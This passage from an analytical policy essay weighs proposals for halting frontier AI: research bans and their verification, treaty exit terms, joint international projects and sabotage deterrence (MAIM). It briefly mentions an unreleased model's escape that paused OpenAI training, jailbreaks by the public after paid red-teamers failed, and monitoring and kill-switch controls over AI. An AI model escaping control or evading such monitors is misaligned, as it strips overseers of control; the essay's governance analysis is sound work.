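The MIRI draft would restrict four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many sites, better ways to make AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Officials would allow some of this research under supervision and ban the rest. Countries could not fund, publish or teach the banned research. Applied research, such as work on medical diagnosis or new materials, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

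That condition is hard to apply, because nobody knows in advance where an idea will lead. The inventors of the transformer tested it mainly on translation, which an official might well have classed as an application. Other innovations speed up the same calculation, which makes an existing model cheaper to run, as the draft allows, but also makes a new one cheaper to train, which the draft is meant to prevent.

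AI research would also become less open. Researchers in sensitive areas might have to register their plans and submit results for review before publication, in a field where many people share code freely. The MIRI team points to American precedents, including the secrecy of nuclear weapons research and the export rules that restricted encryption until 1996. Such restrictions can also hold back useful technology, since encryption now protects ordinary banking and shopping. A voluntary example is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed to avoid the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But those biologists restricted only part of their field, whereas many AI researchers would have to give up their main work.

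The research ban could even prolong the halt. The halt is meant to give researchers time to make AI safe, but some of them need to train models and try new methods to do that. If officials refused doubtful cases out of caution, they would slow the work that is supposed to end the halt.

### Watching the researchers

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance but does not decide which research to ban. Scher considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, a known AI company, and academics or small groups who continue despite a ban.

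Inspectors would concentrate on "high-risk" people and organisations, meaning those whose legitimate work resembles forbidden research or who have the skills and resources to do it. OpenAI and Anthropic would qualify. Estimates of the number of high-risk people range from thousands, counting only the technical staff of frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. Interviewing 20,000 people once a year would take 100 inspectors if each could conduct 200 interviews a year.

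An interview might reveal a gap in someone's account of the past year, or a colleague who has stopped publishing and moved to a military site. Interviews are much worse at identifying liars. Suppose 100 of the 20,000 are breaking the rules, and a lie detector flags 80% of them and 10% of the innocent. It would flag 80 violators and 1,990 innocent people, so about 4% of those flagged would be guilty. Scher acknowledges that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable for screening, and would use them only to prompt further investigation.

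Inspectors could learn more inside a declared company. They could work there permanently, as American inspectors have done at nuclear power plants since 1978, and use AI to search the company's code for forbidden methods without seeing its secrets themselves. They could also check every large training run for undeclared methods. This is one of the more promising ideas, because a secret team with a few chips would eventually want a large data centre to make full use of a discovery. These checks would not help if the team had its own large data centre.

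Finding a secret project depends more on spies and whistleblowers. Scher suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10–30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft would also cancel any contract that forbids staff to report a violation. If each member of a project independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure is 87% for a team of 100 (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) but only 18% for a team of 10.

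Inspectors would still need access to a site after a tip-off. Scher proposes international search warrants, perhaps issued by a judge the host country has accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, and the host country has no right to refuse, but no country has ever used this power.

Scher is "uncertain" how easy a ban would be to verify, and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. The optimistic case relies largely on deterrence. If the research became a crime, most people would stop and investors would leave, and Scher guesses that effort would fall to 1–10% of its current level. If progress slowed in proportion, an improvement that now takes a year would take 10 to 100 years. But at the highest estimated rate of progress, 10% of the effort would still cut the compute needed sixtyfold in a decade. The 1–10% guess,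 which Scher calls speculative, concerns people's willingness to do the work.

### When AI agents do the research

AI agents already do part of the leading companies' research, which weakens the methods that rely on people. If agents did the work of 90 members of that team of 100, the chance of a report would fall from 87% to 18%. A company could move agents to other work without anyone noticing, and could run as many copies as its chips allowed. Once AI can do most of the research, a secret project needs little besides computing power, and Scher regards undeclared data centres as the hardest problem.

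Inspectors could have software read everything an AI agent writes on a monitored chip, which would raise far fewer legal and moral objections than reading everything a person writes. But users can disguise their requests, and the check works only if it covers nearly every chip that can run a capable model.

A stricter rule would let chips run only approved models. To keep new models from becoming good at AI research, governments could limit code to 5% of the training data and require the models to score poorly on tests of research skill. Scher concedes that evaluators cannot currently establish the upper limit of what a model can do. The rule would also come too late for the agents that companies already use because, as Barnett notes, nobody can prove to a rival government that every copy of a model has been deleted.

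### When should a halt end?

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at how eight earlier treaties or sets of treaties end, including agreements on nuclear weapons, warships and the ozone layer. None specified what would count as success. They mostly set out how a country could leave.

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to a cap on training compute and raise it in steps as conditions are met. The table shows how Finke rates possible conditions. Accuracy means the condition tracks the real danger, and sovereignty means countries can still plausibly withdraw if they change their minds.

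| Condition for easing the halt | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A country withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
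| A new body sets the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and some look generous. Finke gives an absence of incidents a medium rating for accuracy, but admits that safe use of today's models may be weak evidence about more capable ones. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also deliberately cause an incident.

Progress in safety is the only condition rated high for accuracy, but it is difficult to turn into a test. In one case Finke describes, paid testers attacked a system for 3,000 hours, and none got it to produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If governments had made the first test their condition, they would have eased the halt too early.

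The MIRI team's suggested conditions for ending a halt are sensible, but here too, two governments could argue for a long time about whether they had been met. The conditions include a field of safety research that has been solving problems for years, agreement among experts that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for easing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

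### START and the price of leaving

START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, had similar terms. It was to last 15 years, and the parties had to meet at least a year before it expired to consider extending it for five years. They could extend it more than once. Either country could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had "jeopardized its supreme interests". It had to describe the events, but nobody else had to agree with its reasons.

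START expired in December 2009 before the two governments had a replacement, although neither had withdrawn. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START*, talks about what should follow began in mid-2006, and neither side wanted to extend the treaty unchanged. The Washington Times (2009) reported that weeks of intensive talks had failed to produce even temporary inspection rules. New START took effect in February 2011, 14 months after START expired, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017).

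New START has expired too. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months. In late September 2026, there was still no treaty to replace New START, and a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

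A gap of 14 months did little harm in 2010, because countries need years to build missiles and submarines. A gap that long could make the AI agreement fail, because the largest data centre could complete more than a dozen training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP in that time.

The length of notice a country must give before leaving matters for the same reason. Suppose the payoffs in the race game are monthly, and the race is decided nine months after a country is free to leave. Staying is worth 3 a month, or 27 over the nine months. Suppose also that the country has prepared in advance, while its rivals need 12 months from the day it gives notice to restart their own projects. With four months' notice, it races alone for eight months at 4 a month and against its rivals for one month at 1, for a total of 33, so it should leave. With 12 months' notice, its rivals are ready by the time it can leave, and leaving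 is worth only 9.

Finke chose four months for a different situation, in which a country outside the agreement is catching up and the members need to respond. Builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time. But an ambitious member could use the same clause to defect just as quickly.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that is much harder to leave. It has no end date, and a departing country must give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The country would still face attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues found no close precedent for these terms. A government that doubted the danger would have little reason to accept them, since leaving the agreement would not let it go back to developing AI.

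Making the halt hard to end could also keep it in place after researchers had made AI safe. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China each a veto over relaxing the limits, and whichever country was behind might use it to stop its rival from pulling further ahead. Finke's version, by contrast, ends unless the parties agree to extend it, so the country most eager to race could end it by refusing.

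Raising the cap in small steps would lower the stakes of each decision. If a step went badly, governments could stop or lower the cap again, but the models trained in the meantime would still exist.

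## A single international AI project

Governments that halt frontier AI development still need someone to do the research that would let them end the halt. One proposal is to give this work to a single project that several governments control together, so that no developer has to rush to stay ahead of another. People often call such plans a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, but the label covers very different designs.

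A shared laboratory would pool scientists and computers without restricting companies. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a project that would be the only one in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Belfield proposes bringing American companies and allied governments together under American leadership. Forethought, a research nonprofit, prefers a company in which states hold shares, like the satellite operator Intelsat. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the details, including a draft treaty.

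| Design | Who joins | Who owns the models | Votes | Private developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared laboratory | Willing states, mostly EU members in the European plans | Depends on the plan | One per country at CERN | Carry on as before |
| MAGIC | Any state that accepts the ban | The consortium, which shares the benefits | Not specified | May build only smaller models |
| Allied project | The United States and democratic allies | The partnership, which may license copies | None; the US decides after consulting allies | Join, or lose access to the newest chips |
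| Intelsat for AGI | The US and eight allies; others can buy shares | The company | By shareholding, with 52% for the US | Work under contract; need approval for the largest runs |

### A laboratory to share

Twelve European governments founded CERN in 1954. None of them could easily afford the accelerators that American physicists were using, and many of their best scientists were leaving. The founders also hoped that shared research would help reconcile countries that had recently been at war. They chose Switzerland to keep the laboratory neutral and accessible, according to Swissinfo. CERN's convention gives each member one vote, rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available.

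The members gave up little by following these rules, because a discovery about subatomic particles gave nobody a weapon or a product to sell. A better way to train AI could provide both. An AI laboratory that published everything would help every competing developer, while one that kept results secret would have to decide which members could see them.

Ho and colleagues distinguish two purposes for a joint project. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would develop or buy advanced AI for countries that would otherwise go without, but it could also spread dangerous technology. An "AI Safety Project" would gather leading researchers to study how to make AI safe. It would need access to the most capable models, which companies might not want to share with a laboratory that has staff from many countries. The project could also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can influence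 a model before its release.

A laboratory without that access could study only models that anyone can download. That research would still be useful, but the failures that matter most may appear first in models that companies keep to themselves. For example, the model whose escape led OpenAI to pause training in August 2026 was unreleased.

European governments have mostly used the CERN name for plans to catch up with the United States and China. In the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025), Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called a partnership to build huge AI data centres "akin to a CERN for AI". She wanted it to help European companies and scientists develop very large models. A spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the reference to CERN was symbolic. The AI professor Holger Hoos and a colleague, Morten Irgens, want a real research centre with CERN's independence,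 but their main aim is also technological sovereignty, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026).

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, gives safety more weight. CFG's *CERN for AI* describes safe and reliable frontier AI as an unsolved scientific problem that Europe can't leave to foreign companies. But the proposed laboratory would also give Europe the computing power to build its own frontier models.

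The newest European plan is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. They will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion, and that its founders want to rely less on American and Chinese providers.

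Private partners have promised €800 million of EFAI's funding over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). That is €160 million a year, enough to buy roughly 6,000 H100s at 2025 prices if the laboratory spent it on nothing else. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the computing power of more than a million H100s. EFAI will also receive public computing time, but it is unlikely to reach the frontier on this budget.

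A shared project like EFAI adds a competitor to the AI race, and EFAI's founders do not present it as a way to end that race. At a Paris conference of European leaders that week, President Macron said Europe had no choice but to accelerate and that he was "convinced that we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reports that the Commission has also chosen a consortium to build an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters.

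### One legal developer

Under MAGIC, members would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP outside the consortium and have cloud companies block them. The consortium's researchers would work in a heavily guarded facility cut off from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. They would first try to match existing models with designs they could prove safe. They would build more capable models only if this worked, and otherwise would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, such as systems for medical research, and all members would share the results.

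Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule, so it is unclear who would decide that a model was safe enough for the next step. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, leaves the judgement to "world leaders and AI experts" without explaining what happens when they disagree. Hausenloy and colleagues also set aside the question of whether governments would agree to the plan.

They discuss technical risks more openly. A single laboratory might try fewer approaches than many independent ones, so they suggest that MAGIC could be a network of up to ten laboratories, though this would make secrets harder to keep. MAGIC's successes could also be dangerous if they leaked. For example, if its researchers found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, other developers could use the method to make their largest models far more capable.

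Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. The American effort to build the atomic bomb employed about 130,000 people without the public learning its purpose. But the Soviet government learned about it from several spies inside the project. Belfield mentions Klaus Fuchs, who was perhaps the most important of them. A secure AI laboratory would also need to keep its secrets from rival governments more than from the public.

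### An alliance and a company of states

Belfield's allied project would start with a pilot. The United States and allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan would commit to buying the next generation of AI chips, build a data centre on American soil and train one frontier model there. If the pilot went well, they would repeat it on a larger scale every year or two. Companies could join and make a profit. Over time, chipmakers would sell their newest chips mainly, or even exclusively, to the project, so companies outside it could not keep up.

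Allies could use the models but would have no vote. Belfield expects any voting system would risk deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so Washington would consult its partners and then decide. An unhappy ally could leave. That threat is serious while the project needs the ally's chips and money, but weaker once both have gone into an American data centre.

Belfield ranks the allied project above a purely American one and private companies on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, relations with rivals and resistance to misuse. It ranks second of the three on security and last on feasibility, so it may never exist. These rankings are one researcher's judgements.

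Intelsat at least shows that the leading country in a technology sometimes accepts limits on its control. The United States founded it in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the Americans could have built the network alone. They chose partners because they wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise set up a monopoly serving mainly rich countries. European governments considered building a rival system, realised that their technology was not good enough, and joined for access to American technology and a say in how the network was run.

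The United States began with about 60% of the votes in Intelsat, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from its partners. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held that much, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. Intelsat covered the globe by 1969, and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

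Forethought's proposed project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed to stop training frontier models, whether or not they joined the project, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and companies. The project would own the models but hire a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic to build them. Anyone else would need the project's permission to train a model using more than 10²⁷ FLOP.

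Most decisions would need a simple majority of the votes, so the United States could make them alone. Deploying a model, releasing its weights or setting the values it should follow would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. *Forethought series*, a summary of the plan, presents the allies' limited influence as an advantage because it would make the project more feasible and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

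Companies can buy up to 23% of the shares but cannot vote. If they bought the full 23%, the American 52% would carry 67.5% of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions. The requirement that six of the nine founders agree would still protect the allies, but the draft treaty leaves it out. The treaty also does not list starting a training run among the major decisions, although the policy on how to develop more capable models safely would need two-thirds of the votes.

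Some researchers would rather not create an intergovernmental project. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* suggests leaving development to companies, under government rules, and encouraging people around the world to buy shares in them. This would be quicker to arrange, which matters if AGI is close. But a small shareholder in a distant country would have little say over whether a training run went ahead.

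### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried before to put a dangerous technology under international ownership. In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The committee thought a country could fool inspectors about what its own plant was doing. If only the authority could legally run such plants, inspectors could prove a violation just by finding another one. MAGIC would simplify inspection in the same way, because any large training run outside it would be illegal.

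Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations that June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying atomic weapons first and keeping the veto. In July, with the talks still under way, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll.

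At the end of December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Stalin already had a large bomb programme in 1946 and might have refused any terms, so the failure can't be blamed entirely on Baruch's wording.

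A joint AI project would face the same dispute over who goes first. China would have to stop its own frontier training before it knew whether the project would share what it built. The Soviet Union also expected the West to outvote it in the atomic authority, and China could expect to be outvoted in Intelsat for AGI. The nine founders would together hold 67% of the shares, so even if China bought all 23% that were for sale, it could not block anything they agreed on.

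### Whose race would end

A joint project ends the race only among the developers that join it or stop, but it can still give them more time for safety work. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its closest American rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If it pauses, the American rival catches up in two months. If all the American companies merged, the combined project could pause for nine months before the Chinese developer caught up. Forethought argues that even a few months could be hugely valuable during very rapid progress, and this benefit doesn't require China's consent. But the members would have to be willing to use up their lead, and a single theft of the model could eliminate it.

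Without China, the race would continue between two blocs. If the Chinese government saw the United States pooling money, chips and talent with its allies, it would have a strong reason to speed up. Forethought would also fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than developers would otherwise attempt, to make the project's lead decisive. Forethought acknowledges that AGI would arrive sooner as a result, and accepts this in return for more control over the pace later. This is risky because the fear of China that justified speeding up would still be there when it was time to slow down.

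Intelsat's history is less encouraging here, because the Soviet Union did not join and in 1971 launched a rival called Intersputnik. That network stayed small and did Intelsat's members little harm, but even a small rival AI project could lose control of its model.

Belfield replies that an allied project could reassure even a rival it excluded. A training run would be harder to hide if several governments had to know about it, and the project could show China edited test results or allow inspections. This might well reduce China's fear of a surprise attack. But it would do less to persuade China to stop competing, since the project would also be openly trying to stay ahead.

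Bringing China in would remove the second bloc, but members would have to share what they most want to protect. Belfield rejects this because of the risk of espionage. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many countries could join the ban while only carefully vetted scientists worked on the most advanced research. A government whose scientists were kept out would have to trust a laboratory it could not see into, while any scientists who were let in could take the methods home. MAGIC's staff would promise not to work on similar projects after they left, but that promise would offer little protection if their own government then hired them.

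Forethought tries to keep China's participation possible by inviting it to buy shares and leaving Taiwan off the list of founders. Excluding Taiwan is an awkward concession because the project would depend on Taiwanese chips. Belfield, who does not expect China to join, includes Taiwan from the start.

### Power without a competitor

Belfield concedes that the allied project would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Whether this makes the world safer depends on the danger considered. Suppose each of four projects has a 5% chance of losing control of its AI, and a single failure is enough for a global catastrophe. The chance of at least one failure is 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴), compared with 5% for a single project. Even if the single project were three times as likely to fail, at 15%, it would be slightly safer than the four together.

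A single project would, however, make abuse of power harder to check. Someone who took it over would face no rival project of similar strength, whereas with four projects they would face three. Worried employees would also have no competitor to join, and there would be no independent frontier model to help find flaws in the project's own. If every country used that model, its flaws would affect all of them. A thief who stole it would have the most capable AI in the world.

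The allies could also lose their influence over time. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the leading project will gain more power over the rest of the world if AI improves quickly, keeps improving for longer and needs less help from outsiders. Countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines have leverage while the project needs more of this hardware. Once American data centres held enough chips for AI to do the remaining research, the allies' votes would count only if the United States chose to respect them.

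Forethought proposes building the allies' rights into the hardware. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt each model's weights, give each founding country a part, and require six of the nine to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

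These measures would make a takeover harder, but they have weaknesses. Chips have to process a model's weights while it runs, so whoever controls the building might be able to copy the weights then. The kill switches also create a risk of wrongful shutdown. If each of the nine founders could shut the project down alone, and each had a 2% chance a year of misusing its switch or losing it to hackers, that risk would be about 17% a year (1 − 0.98⁹). Requiring several founders to act together would reduce the risk but make it easier for the United States to block a shutdown.

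Forethought also argues that a coalition is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single democracy is. A randomly chosen democratic leader might have authoritarian ambitions, but the median leader of a group of democracies is much less likely to. This is a good argument for equal votes, but with 52%, the American president would decide every ordinary question, whatever the median leader wanted.

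Outside scrutiny could provide some protection. The Manhattan Project hid its spending from Congress and even from the vice-president. But Belfield expects an allied AI project to cause public debate in several countries, and wants Congress and the courts to oversee it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends special auditors, a team to estimate the risk of catastrophe that is separate from the people managing that risk, and plans for responding to stolen weights or an internal power grab. Auditors would help most if they reported to several governments. If they reported only to the head of the project, they could do little about a power grab by that person.

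Forethought's treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first. The renegotiation of Intelsat reduced American control, but in 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. If AGI widened the lead instead, the United States would have little reason to give up any votes.

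## Deterring a dash for superintelligence by threat of sabotage

A government that stays outside a joint project could still try to stop it by threatening to disable its data centres before anyone finishes building superintelligence there. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a plan around this threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If every state that nears decisive dominance in AI can expect rivals to sabotage its project, no state should think the attempt worthwhile.

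MAIM relies on threats, but it would also need a good deal of cooperation. Rivals would have to tell each other which projects they would attack, keep talking as the technology changed, and ideally let each other check what their data centres were doing. MAIM also gives states a way to respond to violators when no court or agency can act. The halt treaty allows attacks on forbidden projects for the same reason, but MAIM could begin without a signed agreement.

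### From threat to restraint

A state that saw a rival approaching a red line would escalate in stages, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each stage would give the rival a chance to back down. To keep the standoff stable, states would build data centres far from cities and keep them lightly enough defended that a limited attack could stop them. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) hope that MAIM would hold for some years, until states could verify each other's restraint more reliably.

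In the race game, a state whose rival holds back gets 4 if it races and 3 if it also holds back. Suppose the rival sabotages a racer with probability m, and a sabotaged racer gets 1. Racing is then worth 4 − 3m on average, so the threat deters racing if m is greater than one third.

But Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of RAND, objected in 2025 that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival wreck it. If a sabotaged racer gets 3, the same as a state that held back, racing is worth 4 − m. That is never less than 3, so the state loses nothing by racing. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), adds that the prize could be permanent security and dominance over everyone else. If winning is worth 30 instead of 4, and a sabotaged racer gets 1 rather than 3, m must exceed 93% to deter racing.

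Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway. The racer has to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate warns everyone else. Their defence is reasonable, but they claim only that MAIM would slow a determined racer.

### Seeing the red line

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development fully autonomously. Thousands of them might design the next generation, which would design the one after that. A small lead could then quickly grow into a decisive one.

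Abecassis points out that a state can approach this line in steps, each too small to justify an attack. The share of short research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided doubled between March and October 2026, but no point in that rise would have been a clear signal for Beijing to act. Developers can also get closer to automated research without aiming for it, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too. They often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign spy would have even less information.

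Intentions are just as hard to read. Patell and Guest (2026) mention in *Demonstrating Restraint* that Chinese military researchers treated the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power. China could similarly see a company's training run as a government's bid for dominance.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two errors the United States could make in monitoring China. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a dash to superintelligence. Or it might count the chips correctly but miss a new method. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, which took much less money and hardware to develop than comparable American models.

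High stakes make a false alarm more likely to trigger an attack. Suppose a state would lose 100 if a rival dominated it, and 20 if it stopped the rival's project by attacking. It should attack once it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%. At that threshold, four out of five attacks would hit a project that was not going to dominate anyone. If the feared loss is 1,000, the threshold falls to 2%, so states that are more afraid will act on weaker evidence. Arnold adds that a state expecting an attack has a reason to attack first.

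Inspections would reduce these errors, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage would help states demand them. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with spying and deliberate vagueness. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid.

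Vague threats can deter, but they are easier to apply to attacks on the power grid than to AI development. A national blackout is unmistakable, and no company gets closer to causing one through its normal business, whereas AI companies move closer to automated research with almost every model they release.

### Acting in time and doing lasting damage

Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time. Abecassis notes that others think the recursion could be too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a slow recursion causes a different problem, because China would have little reason to attack if it could keep up by copying or stealing American models. MAIM therefore works best if the recursion is neither very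 fast nor very slow.

Sabotage must also set the rival back for long enough. Hendrycks and Khoja think it could, because the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and because their owners depend on a fragile supply of chips. Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project. Developers save versions of a model during training and can return to the last good one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects and both carried on more slowly, though Abecassis admits the sample is small.

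Physical attacks would have to hit many targets. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre would also leave the developer's methods intact, along with any copies of the model stored elsewhere.

How much damage sabotage must do depends on its aim. If China only wants to stop the United States from getting far ahead, a delay may be enough. An attack that delayed American developers by six months would cut a nine-month lead to three. But China would have to keep developing its own AI to benefit from the delay, and both countries would still be moving towards superintelligence.

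The conditions for sabotage may not last either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains that a project's security would have to be strong enough to keep its models from criminals, yet weak enough for rival governments to monitor and disrupt the project. Few security measures would stop criminals without also stopping governments. *Against racing to AGI* favours deterrence but warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, and that situation would be dangerously unstable.

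### Stopping short of war

A state that carries out sabotage has to survive the response. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that US nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States might also not believe a Chinese threat, since China has issued many "final warnings" followed by little action.

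Washington could instead protect its data centres, hide its progress and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without well-coordinated red lines. The policy would probably be easier to defend in an election than leaving American data centres open to Chinese sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself. They argue that states that fear domination will consider sabotage whether or not anyone has a theory about it, and that it is better to discuss red lines and agree on stages of escalation beforehand. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force.

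Their main point is sound, but the comparison with Iran is not very reassuring. Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in response to the American strikes, whereas the United States and China both have them. Inspectors also lost track of Iran's uranium after the strikes, and an attack on an AI project could likewise drive the work into secret sites, where the attacker would know less about it.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in one of the latest assessments, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. The threat would then become believable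 only when little time was left to carry it out.

Delaney tried to put numbers on the whole sequence, with China as the state making the threat:

- There is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage.
- If that happened, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war.

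Together these give about 25%. They are one researcher's guesses, but anyone relying on MAIM would need much better odds at every step. A six-month delay is also far shorter than the lasting standoff that would give researchers time to make superintelligence safe.

### The nuclear comparison

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, but the two work quite differently.

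| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards dominance in AI |
| How visible it is | Sensors detect launches, and explosions are unmistakable | Progress is gradual and partly hidden in software |
| When the other side acts | Once an attack is under way | Before the rival succeeds |
| What keeps the peace | Weapons that survive a first strike | AI projects that stay open to sabotage |

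*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D the damage from nuclear war, and I a loss the attacker suffers either way. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/π. With D at 100 and I at 1, winning must be worth more than about 12 if the strike has a 90% chance of success, and more than 910 if it has a 10% chance. As long as both sides' weapons would probably survive, neither gains by striking first, and both can wait.

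Waiting is much more dangerous in the paper's model of an AGI race. The first country to build an AGI it controls dominates the other, which then cannot strike back. If the leader loses control of its AGI, both countries are ruined. Sabotage would have to replace the missing second strike, which works only if it comes before the leader succeeds. Mazarr therefore thinks MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. MAD prevented war by making a first strike futile, whereas MAIM depends on a first strike that works. Mazarr and the two other RAND researchers feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

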